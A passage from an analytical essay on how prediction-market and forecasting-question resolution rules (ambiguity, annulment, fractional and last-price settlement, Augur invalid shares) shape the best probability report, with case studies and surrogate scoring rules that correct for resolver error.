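Gil's main example of an ambiguous question is a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. By 2021 a company called Supermeat had a test kitchen that served cultured meat, initially for free. It was unclear whether this was a restaurant, whether giving food away counted as selling it, and whether "regularly" applied to the whole period or only to the end of it. The bettors brought in an arbiter, who made a ruling but was still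 not certain it was right.

Gil argues that if such rulings are hard to predict, forecasters have to predict the arbiter's behavior, which discourages many from taking part. Cautious forecasters dislike the added risk, and people who came to think about cultured meat may not want to study an arbiter's habits. Some will also worry that the arbiter has a stake in the result. Those who remain produce forecasts that are harder for the asker to use.

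In a footnote, Gil adds that these drawbacks are significant only if the ruling is hard to predict. Often everyone understands the spirit of the question and trusts the resolver to follow it, so forecasters can predict the event in that sense. In the model, v is then close to 0 or 1. If everyone knows that the resolver counts buses, the best report is 0.7, the probability that the bridge opens in the resolver's sense. The penalty of bv(1 − v) disappears, even though the written criteria are as vague as before.

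Readers also need to know the resolver's habits. If a resolver always takes the narrow reading, forecasters can predict this, but a cyclist who doesn't know it will misread the resulting probability of 0.2.

Some forecasters do avoid vague questions, as Gil expects. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an AI system that bets on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange. Its developers excluded a market that depended on a ranking of AI models, because the rules did not specify which ranking to use and the plausible ones can differ on the same day. They concluded that the result would depend on which ranking the operator chose, and they did not want their system to forecast that choice.

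The complaint is common on Manifold, a play-money site where the person who writes a question usually also resolves it. In 2022 a Manifold question asked how much of a day would pass before somebody pressed a red button that took down a discussion site's front page. Within hours a bug let an unauthorized user press the button, and the page went down. Anyone who had bet on an early takedown seemed to have won, but the question's author decided that the press didn't count, kept the market open, and later cancelled it. Critics of the site argue that on questions like these a serious trader would research the author. For a vague question about whether Russia would use chemical weapons, it might be most useful to research the author's opinions about Russia and Ukraine.

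Other traders reply that a trader can ask in the comments how the author would rule on a hypothetical case. In the bridge example, a reliable answer would be worth the 0.06 calculated earlier, and because everybody could read it, it would also make the forecasts easier to interpret. But people can only ask about problems they have thought of, and few would have asked about a bug in the button before it happened. Some traders may also prefer to bet on their guess before asking, since a public reply removes their advantage.

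### The North Korean missile contract

Precise criteria can cause a different problem. In 2006 the Dublin exchange Tradesports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by 31 July. The contract paid $100 for yes and nothing for no, so a price of $40 would suggest a probability of about 0.4 that it would resolve yes. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source for confirming the launch.

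On 4 July, US time, North Korea fired seven missiles. The Department said that they had landed in the Sea of Japan, but did not say that any had left North Korean airspace. Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, records that the president's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, told reporters they had gone about 275 miles. His statement was not the confirmation that the rules required. Gil quotes a Tradesports spokesman who said that the exchange had asked the Department repeatedly, but that officials had refused to comment on missiles and airspace on national security grounds. On 17 July the exchange announced that it would not use unverifiable confirmations from third parties. It eventually settled the contract at zero. *To the Pink Sheets! Tradesports’ Bad Call* (2006) reports that people who had bet on the launch lost their whole stake.

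The contract kept trading after the launch, when almost all the uncertainty was about the ruling. A trader's letter in National Review that July put the last trade at 33.5. Everyone following the market knew by then that the missiles had been launched. In the model's terms, a was near 0, b was near 1, and the price was roughly an estimate of v.

Observers at the time interpreted it similarly. skirchner (2006), in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*, wrote that the price probably reflected confusion over the terms and the Department's willingness to release information more than the prospects for launches. The blog Chicago Boyz called the market a contract on the exchange's own decision-making, but added that the Department might still confirm a launch before the deadline. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2006), in *A Predictions Markets Mess*, wrote that such markets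 no longer predicted whether a launch would occur, only whether the Department would acknowledge it.

Before 4 July the clause about the Department probably seemed harmless. A trader who gave a launch a 30% chance, and thought the Department was 95% likely to confirm one, would have valued the contract at 28.5 instead of 30. After the launch, the price depended almost entirely on that clause. Gil thinks traders had mostly assumed that a confirmation would follow any launch, so the people who wanted a forecast of the launch got a useful one and the traders lost money. If the traders had foreseen the Department's silence, they would have kept their money, but they would have been forecasting the Department's response instead of the launch.

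Chris Masse, a commentator on prediction markets, complained in a comment on *To the Pink Sheets!* that Tradesports had apologized and promised reforms but compensated no one. Chicago Boyz reported on 25 July that the exchange had introduced better procedures for settlement disputes. Twenty years later, *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026), on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, used the case to illustrate how odd circumstances can defeat a very specific definition. It suggests betting on whether anyone will factor certain large numbers used to test encryption, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying.

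### Letter and spirit

While the contract was still open, traders argued on a mailing list about whether Tradesports should pay. In the first post, *north korean contract*, james (2006) thought the contract was really about whether North Korea would show clear aggression towards its neighbours. On that view, the Department's reticence was a reason to settle at zero. Another trader replied that the contract was about whether North Korea would test any missiles, which it had. This trader also believed the wording had been satisfied, because the White House had confirmed the distance and the Department had stood by the statement. A third pointed out that people who had bet against a launch had relied on the rules and would have complained if the exchange had set them aside.

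These traders disagreed about both the letter and the spirit of the question, which counts against the view that the spirit is easier to agree on. A commenter on Fortnow's post drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the exchange had caused the dispute by naming one source in advance, a step meant to prevent disputes. The commenter wanted the exchange to act as an open-minded judge, free to use any source.

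Forecasters have had the same argument about questions in general. Those who favour principles compare forecasting to accounting, where some systems try to write a rule for every case and others state broad aims and trust accountants to apply them. They argue that detailed rules fail when a data source closes or changes its method, and that a forecast which then depends on the rule instead of the event is of little use. They propose that resolvers use the question's purpose to interpret unclear wording, but not to override clear wording.

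Defenders of fixed rules reply that people disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous. A small group of like-minded people can settle this by discussion, but thousands of strangers with money at stake probably can't. The defenders would accept an occasional silly result in exchange for knowing in advance how the resolver will decide.

Most of this disagreement is about b. Everyone involved agrees that the resolver should follow clear wording, but the proposal to use intent in borderline cases works only if people can agree on which cases are borderline. In the bridge example, someone who thinks "traffic" plainly means cars will see a clear no where others see room for interpretation, and will think a resolver who counts buses has broken the rules.

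Gil describes the choice as a trade-off between ambiguity and alignment, his term for how well the question matches what the asker cares about. Tight wording leaves the resolver little discretion but may settle the question on a technicality. Looser wording lets a trusted resolver rule on what the question was meant to ask, but leaves some uncertainty about the ruling. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* lists a similar problem, "rigor-relevance trade-offs", first among the challenges for forecasting research.

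A tightly worded question can also resolve yes because of an event it wasn't meant to cover. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about whether a government will nationalize an AI lab. If the US government took over Ford to rescue its car business, the answer could technically be yes, because Ford had a research division working on self-driving cars. Another example, adapted from a real forecasting tournament, is a question about loss of life in an incident in the South China Sea. It is meant to measure military tension, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would satisfy it.

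Both sides of the debate can reasonably want v to be close to 0 or 1. A strict resolver achieves this if forecasters know how strict the resolver is, and a flexible one does so by publishing past rulings and answering hypothetical questions. The choice between them should then depend on whose usual reading is closer to what readers want to know. Some platforms avoid the choice by resolving unclear cases to a fraction between 0 and 1.

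*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) provides evidence from resolved Polymarket markets about which kinds of wording lead to disputes. Traders formally challenged the proposed outcome in 1,634 of the 529,408 markets with data on challenges, or 0.31%. The challenged markets accounted for 8.6% of trading volume, so disputes affected far more of the trading than the count of markets suggests.

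The dispute rate depended heavily on the source of the answer:

| How the market resolves | Share disputed |
|---|---|
| Price feed recorded on a blockchain | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 0.15% |
| The market's own description, with no separate source | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |

Mahrous also compared disputed markets with undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. Markets with at least one clause about edge cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute of those with none. But among markets that had such clauses, those covering more cases had fewer disputes. Mahrous suggests that people write these clauses when they expect trouble, which would explain both results. The comparison can't show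 that adding a clause prevents disputes, and a dispute may be about a plain mistake as well as a vague rule. Still, it suggests that a forecaster should be more wary of the resolution when the rules have only one clause about edge cases.

### Differences in wording and differences in price

If traders forecast the recorded outcome, two contracts on the same news but with different criteria should have different prices. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten real-money platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025, to look for such differences.

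To find related contracts, the researchers first discarded pairs on the same platform, in different subject categories or with no overlap in time. For each remaining contract, they retrieved the 20 with the most similar text. They then used a language model to compare the full rules, including sources and deadlines, and label whether two contracts would resolve yes in exactly the same circumstances or one was a stricter version of the other. A person checked 1,000 pairs from this last stage, and their labels closely matched the model's (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 6% of the events had a related contract on another platform.

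Gebele and Matthes found that prices for matching contracts typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs, even in busy markets. This is weak evidence about wording, because the matching was designed to find contracts with the same meaning. They attribute the gaps to obstacles to trading. Someone who buys yes on one platform and no on the other must leave money on both until the contracts resolve, so few people trade enough this way to bring the prices together. Some of the gap could still come from v. Kalshi refers outcomes to a review committee, while Polymarket lets token holders settle disputes, and traders may expect them to treat the same borderline case differently. Gebele and Matthes assume that every market follows its stated rules, so we can't tell from their figures how much this matters.

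The 2024 US presidential election is a better test because the criteria actually differed. Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory depended on the television networks' calls, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated in January. If Trump had been called the winner but had died or withdrawn before the inauguration, only Polymarket's contract would have paid out. Before the first major call on election night, the two prices differed by about $0.03 on average for a contract paying $1, and by up to $0.07 for sustained periods.

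Wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap of that size. If Trump had roughly even odds of winning, a $0.03 difference due only to the criteria would imply a 6% chance that a declared winner would fail to take office within eleven weeks, which seems too high. Kalshi's traders also had to wait until January for their money, and the two platforms served partly different groups of people. The $0.03 gap therefore combines the effects of the criteria, the delay and the separate markets, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

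Even careful readers can miss a difference in criteria. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on the highest temperature in New York City on a given day, but Kalshi used the Central Park weather station and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures. Gebele and Matthes's language model classified the contracts as equivalent, and so did the person who checked its output.

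## Annulled, partial and revised resolutions

In the examples so far, the resolver entered a 0 or a 1. Platforms can also cancel a question, enter a number in between, postpone the ruling or reverse it later, and each of these can change the best report.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Harbour Street bridge a 0.6 chance of reopening in time. If it does, the city will probably open it in stages, and the forecaster expects the website to annul the question half the time because nobody can agree which stage counts. If the bridge stays shut, the chance of annulment is only 0.1. Ignoring ordinary mistakes, the website scores a yes with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and a no with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. In the remaining 0.34 of cases it scores nothing, so the report makes no difference. The expected Brier score is

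0.30[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.36[1 − r²].

This is 0.66 times the expected score on an ordinary question with a 0.30/0.66, or about 0.45, chance of yes. The best report is therefore about 0.45, although the forecaster thinks the bridge will probably open.

If n1 is the chance of annulment when the event occurs and n0 the chance when it doesn't, the best report is

r = p(1 − n1) / [p(1 − n1) + (1 − p)(1 − n0)].

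This is the probability of yes given that the question is resolved, and it is the best report under every strictly proper rule. Annulment multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by (1 − n1)/(1 − n0), which is 5/9 in the example.

| Annulled if the event occurs (n1) | Annulled if it doesn't (n0) | Total chance of annulment | Best report when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
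| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |

The total chance of annulment is a poor guide to the size of the shift, so a platform cannot tell from its annulment rate alone whether its forecasts are distorted. If the resolver also makes mistakes at the usual rates of 0.05 and 0.10 on the questions it resolves, applying the shift formula to 0.45 gives a best report of 0.44.

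### When annulment is harmless

Annulment does not change the best report when it is equally likely whether or not the event happens (n1 = n0). For example, a website might annul a question that gives two different deadlines by accident. The typing error has nothing to do with the construction work, so forecasters can ignore the possibility of annulment.

Annulment is more harmful when a crisis removes the data. Suppose a question asks whether a country's official inflation rate will exceed 100%, and a forecaster gives this a 0.30 chance. The government has a 0.60 chance of suspending publication if inflation goes that high, and a 0.05 chance otherwise. The report with the best expected score is 0.12/0.785 = 0.15, about half the forecaster's actual probability. Metaculus tries to prevent this by replacing a defunct source with a functional equivalent, unless the question rules that out.

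People can also make annulment depend on the outcome. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay by the Manifold user dreev, gives the example of a market creator who bets heavily that aliens will arrive by Christmas. If none arrive, the creator starts a debate about what "aliens" meant and suggests refunding everybody. A commenter recalls a Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election that had a fixed list of candidates. When Biden withdrew, the site couldn't add Harris, and the moderators decided to cancel the market only if she won. A trader who gave Trump a 50% chance and Harris 49% should then have valued Trump at 0.50/0.51, or 98%.

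Readers sometimes want the conditional probability. Horse-racing bookmakers commonly refund bets on a horse that is withdrawn before the start. A withdrawn horse can't win, so all the annulments come from cases that would otherwise resolve as no, and the odds describe the horse's chances if it runs. Metaculus deliberately uses annulment this way in its "conditional pairs". One question might be whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and the other whether it will rain tomorrow if it stays dry today. Metaculus annuls the question whose condition turns out to be false and scores the other.

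The derivation assumes that the report doesn't affect the chance of annulment. This fails if somebody uses the forecast to make a decision. In another of dreev's examples, a person sets up a market on whether they would be happy with an expensive headset, and will cancel the market if the price persuades them not to buy. A trader who thinks the chance of happiness is only 10% has little reason to push the price down. If the trader is right, the person doesn't buy and the trader gets a refund. If the trader is wrong and the person buys anyway, the trader loses money.

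### Outcomes that nobody can collect on

If the website never scores forecasts when the answer is yes, the best report is 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Gil mentions the extreme case, human extinction, under the heading "Dead people can't get paid". Someone who gives extinction this century a 10% chance can report 0 without risk, even under the logarithmic score, because no one would be left to apply its infinite penalty.

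Less drastic events have nearly the same effect. Suppose a question asks whether a disaster will destroy the country's communications, and the website has a 5% chance of surviving such a disaster to score the answers. A forecaster who believes the disaster has a probability of 0.10 then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.005/0.905, or about 0.006. Raising the reward for a correct yes wouldn't restore the incentive to report 0.10 unless the payment could reach the forecaster before the disaster or survive it.

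Some questions have no workable way to resolve as no, so they can realistically only resolve as yes or be annulled. Metaculus gives this as a reason for annulling them. A forecaster who expected the website to score every yes and annul everything else would report a probability of 1, even for an unlikely event. Annulling such a question whatever happens removes that incentive but wastes the forecasts.

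### Resolving to a fraction

A resolver who can't choose between yes and no may enter a fraction instead. On Manifold, the author of a market can decide that an outcome counts as, say, 75% yes. Let z be any number from 0 to 1, and let m be the forecaster's expected value of z. The expected Brier score is

1 − Var(z) − (r − m)²,

where Var(z) is the variance of the recorded fraction. The report appears only in the last term, so the best report is m. The logarithmic score for a fraction is z ln r + (1 − z) ln(1 − r). Its expected value is m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r), which also peaks at r = m. In both cases the best report is the expected fraction.

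The forecaster in the earlier example gives a full reopening a 0.2 chance and a reopening only to buses and bicycles a 0.5 chance. When the resolver had to pick a reading, the best report was 0.5 and the expected Brier score was 0.75. If the resolver always enters 0.6 for a partial opening, the best report is still 0.5, but the expected score rises to 0.87 because the forecaster no longer has to guess the reading.

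The forecaster still has to predict which fraction the resolver will enter. If the resolver is equally likely to enter 0.3 or 0.9 for a partial opening, the expected fraction is still 0.6, but the uncertainty reduces that gain by 0.045.

Fixing the fraction in advance removes the uncertainty about its size. The token votes that settle Polymarket's disputes run on a system called UMA. UMA's *Polymarket*, a guide for people who check proposed answers, gives default values of 0 for no, 1 for yes and 0.5 for an answer that cannot be determined. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* warns voters against using the 0.5 as a compromise. It is for questions that no objective evidence can settle, and a badly written question should still resolve on the facts. (A panel could also produce a fraction by averaging its members' votes.)

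A fixed value of 0.5 distorts forecasts of rare events. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and the question has a 10% chance of resolving at 0.5 whether or not it happens. The best report is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, most of which comes from the chance that nobody can determine the answer. According to the Guide, prices often settle near 50 cents when traders expect a 0.5 resolution, and a casual reader could easily mistake that for an even chance of the event.

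### Settling at the last price

Kalshi can also resolve a contract to a fraction. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes a rule that lets the exchange settle a contract at the last traded price when it considers the outcome unresolvable. Kalshi's sports terms have a similar rule for when a league cancels its whole season, in which case the exchange determines the "last fair price".

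This kind of rule became controversial in 2026. Kalshi had a contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would leave office before 1 March. Under its terms, if he died, the exchange would settle at the last price before his death. US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* puts the settlement at 39.5%, although many traders had expected the full payout for yes.

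A simple model shows what a trader should have been willing to pay. Let l be the chance that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and d the chance that he dies in office before it. If the price x stays constant until his death, then a contract is worth

x = l + dx, so x = l/(1 − d).

A buyer who paid x gets x back if the leader dies in office, so the rule works like annulment. The price is therefore the probability that he leaves office given that he doesn't die in it. If the probability that he leaves alive is l = 0.05 and the probability that he dies in office is d = 0.30, his total chance of leaving is 0.35, but the contract is worth only 0.07.

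If traders instead expect the price to reach 0.40 before the death, as rumours spread, the contract is worth 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.17 today. They then have to forecast what other traders will pay, including those who haven't read the rules. According to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*, traders who sued Kalshi argued that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. If so, a price near 40% suggests that many buyers had overlooked the exception or expected others to.

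InGame reports that a disclaimer Kalshi posted during the episode referred to the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". That moment came after the rumours, so using that price would in effect have paid traders for the death. Kalshi used the earlier price and, as Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, said it had reimbursed all fees and net losses, though some traders disputed that. Kalshi then wrote the exception into its general rulebook, effective 17 March, and allowed a committee to set a fair value if needed. Two other exchanges, Gemini and PredictIt, had contracts that counted death as leaving office, so their prices forecast a different event from Kalshi's.

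### Contracts that pay out on an invalid ruling

A platform can also let people bet on whether a market will be annulled. Augur, a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, calls a market invalid if its outcome is ambiguous, subjective or unknown. Its first version split the money in an invalid market equally among the listed outcomes, so with three outcomes, a share in any of them paid one third. This rule made it profitable to create faulty markets on purpose.

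Binance describes a market on the price of Ethereum's currency at the end of March 2019. Traders could bet on a price above $1,000, between $100 and $1,000, or below $100, and the middle range was by far the most likely. But the market expired several hours before the time its rules set for measuring the price, so it might well be invalid. If it was ruled invalid, a share in any of the three outcomes would pay one third of the full payout. The creator could sell shares in the middle range for more than that but less than they seemed to be worth. After an invalid ruling, a buyer who had paid two thirds would get back half their money, and the seller, who had put up the other third and held the two remaining outcomes, would double theirs.

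Creators forfeited a bond if their market was invalid, but the bond did not grow with trading volume, so it hardly discouraged large frauds. Breaker Mag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019) reports a similar complaint about markets with subtle mistakes in their descriptions, such as errors typical of non-native English.

Augur's second version, launched in 2020 (The Block, *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler*), addressed the loophole by making "Invalid" an outcome with its own shares (Augur, *Trading FAQ*). If a market is ruled invalid, each Invalid share pays one DAI, a token worth about a dollar, and all other shares pay nothing.

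In the example that opened this section, the fair prices would be 0.30 for Yes, 0.36 for No and 0.34 for Invalid. A reader can see the risk of annulment from the Invalid price and calculate the probability of yes on a valid question as 0.30/(1 − 0.34) = 0.45. A trader who wants a refund if the market fails can buy one Yes share and 0.45 of an Invalid share. This bundle costs 0.45 and pays 1.00 on a yes or 0.45 on an invalid ruling, so it is worth the same as a Yes contract on a platform that annuls.

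These prices still don't reveal the forecaster's belief of 0.6. They show a 0.34 chance of annulment, but not how much of that chance comes from cases in which the bridge opens, so they would fit any belief from 0.30 to 0.64.

Invalid shares also reward people for finding faults in a question, and Gil warns that they can reward creating them too. A creator can write a subtly defective question and buy Invalid shares while they are cheap. Augur's white paper, *Augur* (2015), describes a deterrent in which the creator's bond rises whenever more than 1% of recently settled markets were invalid. For platforms without Invalid shares, Gil suggests asking a second question about whether the first will resolve as ambiguous, but notes that this could double the number of questions.

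### Rulings that change

When a resolver corrects a mistake, the best report depends on whether the website scores the first ruling or the corrected one. If the original bridge forecaster believes 0.80 and the usual error rates apply, the best report on the first ruling is 0.73. Suppose a later review corrects half of each kind of mistake and never overturns a correct ruling. The error rates fall to 0.025 and 0.05, and the best report on the final ruling is 0.025 + 0.925 × 0.80 = 0.765.

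Reviews may catch one kind of mistake more often than the other. A dated photograph can easily prove a missed reopening, so a review might catch 80% of those mistakes and none of the false positives. The best report would then be 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.80 = 0.794, very close to the belief of 0.80 because the remaining mistakes almost cancel.

A tournament might award half its points on the first ruling and half on the final one. The best report is then the average of the two resolution probabilities, or 0.7475 with the even-handed review. Prizes have a similar effect when the organizer pays them out on the first ruling and never reclaims them, even if the website later corrects its leaderboard.

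Platforms differ in when they stop accepting corrections. Metaculus can correct a ruling at its discretion, and a question may also specify two stages. For example, an election question may resolve on the initial call but change if the final count differs. Under Kalshi's sports terms, a change to a result, such as a league stripping a team of its title, counts only if it happens before the contract's expiration date. A forecaster who expects a doping inquiry to overturn a victory therefore also has to estimate how long the inquiry will take.

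### Postponing the ruling

Waiting can prevent a mistake that the resolver would otherwise have to correct. UMA's voters can answer "too early", for example if somebody requests a ruling on a basketball game before it has been played. Under UMA's guidelines, this answer is for requests made before a question's final date, and the 0.5 answer is for requests made afterwards. Polymarket Guide's *Evolving Use of P4* discusses a proposal to pause a disputed market with a "too early" answer until more evidence emerged. Kalshi amended its rules so that it can delay a contract's expiration when it can't measure the result on the original date.

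Delaying a resolution helps if better evidence is coming, but it can't settle the meaning of an ambiguous term such as "traffic". If a tournament ends before the question resolves, the delay can in effect annul the question for that tournament. When a yes can be proved quickly but a no takes months to establish, the questions resolved by the closing date will include too many yeses. Forecasters who care about their place in that tournament then have an incentive to report a higher probability of yes than they believe.

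### One borderline case under four policies

The forecaster in the earlier example gives a full reopening a 0.2 chance, a partial one 0.5 and no reopening 0.3. The table shows the best probability for this forecaster to report under each policy for handling a partial reopening. In the last row, the website waits for the city's official report, and the forecaster thinks a partial reopening has a 0.7 chance of appearing there as a reopening.

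| Policy for a partial opening | What the forecaster has to predict about the resolver | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer | Which reading the resolver will choose (0.6 chance of yes) | 0.50 |
| Annul | Whether the resolver will consider the case too unclear to score | 0.40 |
| Enter a fixed 0.5 | Whether the resolver will consider the case undeterminable | 0.45 |
| Wait for the city | What the later source will record, and whether the resolver will follow it | 0.55 |

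All four reports come from the same beliefs about the bridge.

Forecasters may not know which policy will apply. When data are missing, for instance, Kalshi's rules allow the exchange to divide the payout fairly between the two sides or delay expiration. If the bridge website were equally likely to annul a partial opening or enter 0.5, the expected recorded value would be 0.325, and the probability that the website scores the question would be 0.75. The best report would be 0.325/0.75, or about 0.43.

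## Scores that correct for resolver error

A forecaster who expects the resolver to miss some reopenings will report 0.73 for the Harbour Street bridge while believing 0.80. If the website's operators know the resolver's error rates, they can adjust the score for each recorded outcome so that reporting 0.80 gives the forecaster the best expected score. They can do this even though they see only the recorded outcome.

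### The surrogate score

Let S(r, 1) be the score that a report r would earn if the event happened, and S(r, 0) the score if it didn't, under any strictly proper rule. The website would like to award these clean scores but cannot see the event. Suppose it awards A when the resolver enters a 1 and B when the resolver enters a 0. If the bridge reopened, the forecaster receives (1 − e1)A + e1B on average. If it stayed shut, they receive e0A + (1 − e0)B. The website needs these averages to match the clean scores:

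(1 − e1)A + e1B = S(r, 1)

e0A + (1 − e0)B = S(r, 0).

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − e0 and the bottom one by e1, then subtracting, eliminates B. A similar step eliminates A. The solution is

A = [(1 − e0)S(r, 1) − e1S(r, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

B = [(1 − e1)S(r, 0) − e0S(r, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) uses these formulas to adapt any strictly proper rule to a noisy record. The idea comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, which used the same correction to train classifiers on mislabelled examples.

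Substituting A and B back into the averages confirms that they work. If the event happened, the average is

{[(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0]S(r, 1) + [e1(1 − e1) − (1 − e1)e1]S(r, 0)} / (1 − e0 − e1).

The bracket in front of S(r, 0) is zero, and the bracket in front of S(r, 1) equals 1 − e0 − e1, so the average is S(r, 1). If the event didn't happen, the average is

{[e0(1 − e0) − (1 − e0)e0]S(r, 1) + [(1 − e0)(1 − e1) − e0e1]S(r, 0)} / (1 − e0 − e1),

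which is S(r, 0) for the same reason.

For the bridge, a report of 0.80 has clean Brier scores of 0.96 and 0.36. The surrogate scores are

A = (0.95 × 0.96 − 0.10 × 0.36)/0.85 = 1.031

B = (0.90 × 0.36 − 0.05 × 0.96)/0.85 = 0.325.

If the bridge reopened, the forecaster's average score is 0.9 × 1.031 + 0.1 × 0.325 = 0.96. If it stayed shut, the average is 0.05 × 1.031 + 0.95 × 0.325 = 0.36. The score for a recorded reopening, 1.031, is higher than any clean Brier score because it has to make up for the score being too low when the resolver misses a reopening.

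The surrogate score matches the clean score on average whether or not the event happens, so the forecaster's expected score is the same as with a perfect resolver. The best report is therefore p, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the error rates. The timid forecaster who reports 0.70 scored higher against the uncorrected record than the accurate one who reports 0.80. The correction reverses that order, with surrogate scores averaging 0.84 for the accurate forecaster and 0.83 for the timid one.

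The correction works only if the forecaster has no private information about the resolver. Liu and colleagues require the record to be independent of the forecaster's information, given whether the event happened. Suppose the forecaster learns that the administrator will be on holiday, which raises the false-negative rate on this question to 0.30 and lowers the resolution probability to 0.57. If the website still corrects for a false-negative rate of 0.10, the forecaster's best report is (0.57 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.61.

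### The price in variance

A surrogate score is right on average but noisy on each question. For a fixed report, Liu and colleagues give its variance as

q(1 − q)[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)]² / (1 − e0 − e1)².

For the bridge, the surrogate score has a variance of 0.098, compared with 0.058 for the clean score. The website therefore needs 1.7 times as many questions to estimate a forecaster's average score equally precisely, and the same factor applies to comparing forecasters. The accurate forecaster's lead over the timid one would reach twice its standard error after 256 questions like this one if resolutions were error-free, but it takes about 437 with surrogate scores.

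The table uses a belief and report of 0.80. The average score stays at 0.84 as the error rates grow.

| e0 | e1 | Score if z = 1 | Score if z = 0 | Variance | Questions needed, relative to a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.098 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0.165 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.56 | 0.06 | 0.562 | 9.8 |
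| 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.56 | −1.44 | 8.482 | 147 |

In the last row, the resolver enters a 1 with probability 0.40 if the bridge reopened and 0.30 if it didn't. Reopening raises the chance of a recorded 1 by only ten percentage points but must change the average payment by 0.60, so the two payments must be 6.00 apart. As e0 + e1 approaches 1, the record depends less and less on the event, and the payments needed to reproduce the clean score grow without limit, until at exactly 1 the formulas divide by zero.

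The scores in the last row would be hard to use in a tournament that pays them out in money, because an accurate forecaster would owe 1.44 on 62% of the questions. Liu and Chen avoid the worst cases by giving every report a score of zero when the estimated error rates sum to nearly 1.

### Converting the report instead

The website can also correct the report and leave the scoring rule alone. It asks for the forecaster's belief about the event, converts the answer to a resolution probability, and scores the converted number against the record:

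S(e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)r, z).

A forecaster who reports 0.80 is scored as if they had reported 0.73. Since S is strictly proper, the forecaster expects the best score when the converted number equals q, which happens only when r = p. The converted score is therefore strictly proper for the event too. It also stays within the original range, because it is S applied to the converted number.

It doesn't reproduce the clean score, however. The table compares the Brier scores that a report of 0.80 earns under each method.

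| Method | Score if z = 1 | Score if z = 0 | Average if the bridge reopened | Average if it stayed shut | Overall average | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score, perfect record | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.840 | 0.80 |
| No correction | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.900 | 0.390 | 0.798 | 0.73 |
| Surrogate score | 1.031 | 0.325 | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.840 | 0.80 |
| Converted report | 0.927 | 0.467 | 0.881 | 0.490 | 0.803 | 0.80 |

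A score can thus be proper under noise without being unbiased. It is proper if the forecaster's belief about the event is the best report, and unbiased if its average equals the clean score. A website's operators can convert the reports if they only want honest forecasts, but they need an unbiased score to tell whether forecasters improved between two years. Suppose a more careful administrator halves both error rates and a forecaster keeps reporting 0.80. The forecaster's average converted score rises from 0.803 to 0.820, while their average surrogate score is 0.84 in both years, as long as the website updates the error rates it uses.

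A website that asks only for yes-or-no answers can use a simpler correction. Natarajan and colleagues show that it only needs to weight the two kinds of recorded mistake differently. With the bridge rates, the penalty should be 0.525 for answering no when the record is yes and 0.475 for answering yes when the record is no. A forecaster then does best to answer yes when q is above 0.475, which is equivalent to p being above one half.

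### Properization and unbiased proxies

Converting the report is an example of a general method that *Properization* describes. The scorer starts with any score that may reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs, works out the best report for each belief, and substitutes it for the belief a forecaster states. Forecasters then get the best available expected score by stating what they believe.

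The method guarantees a proper score but not a strictly proper one. Under the score 1 − |r − y|, which rewards certainty, all reports above one half earn the same score after the substitution, so the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish 0.60 from 0.90. Converting p to q avoids this problem because different beliefs give different values of q, unless the error rates sum to 1.

For forecasts of a quantity, the scorer widens each forecast to allow for measurement error, so that forecasters don't have to. *Properization* shows that blurring the observation instead, as some weather researchers have proposed, fails because forecasters then score best by including the blur in their forecasts.

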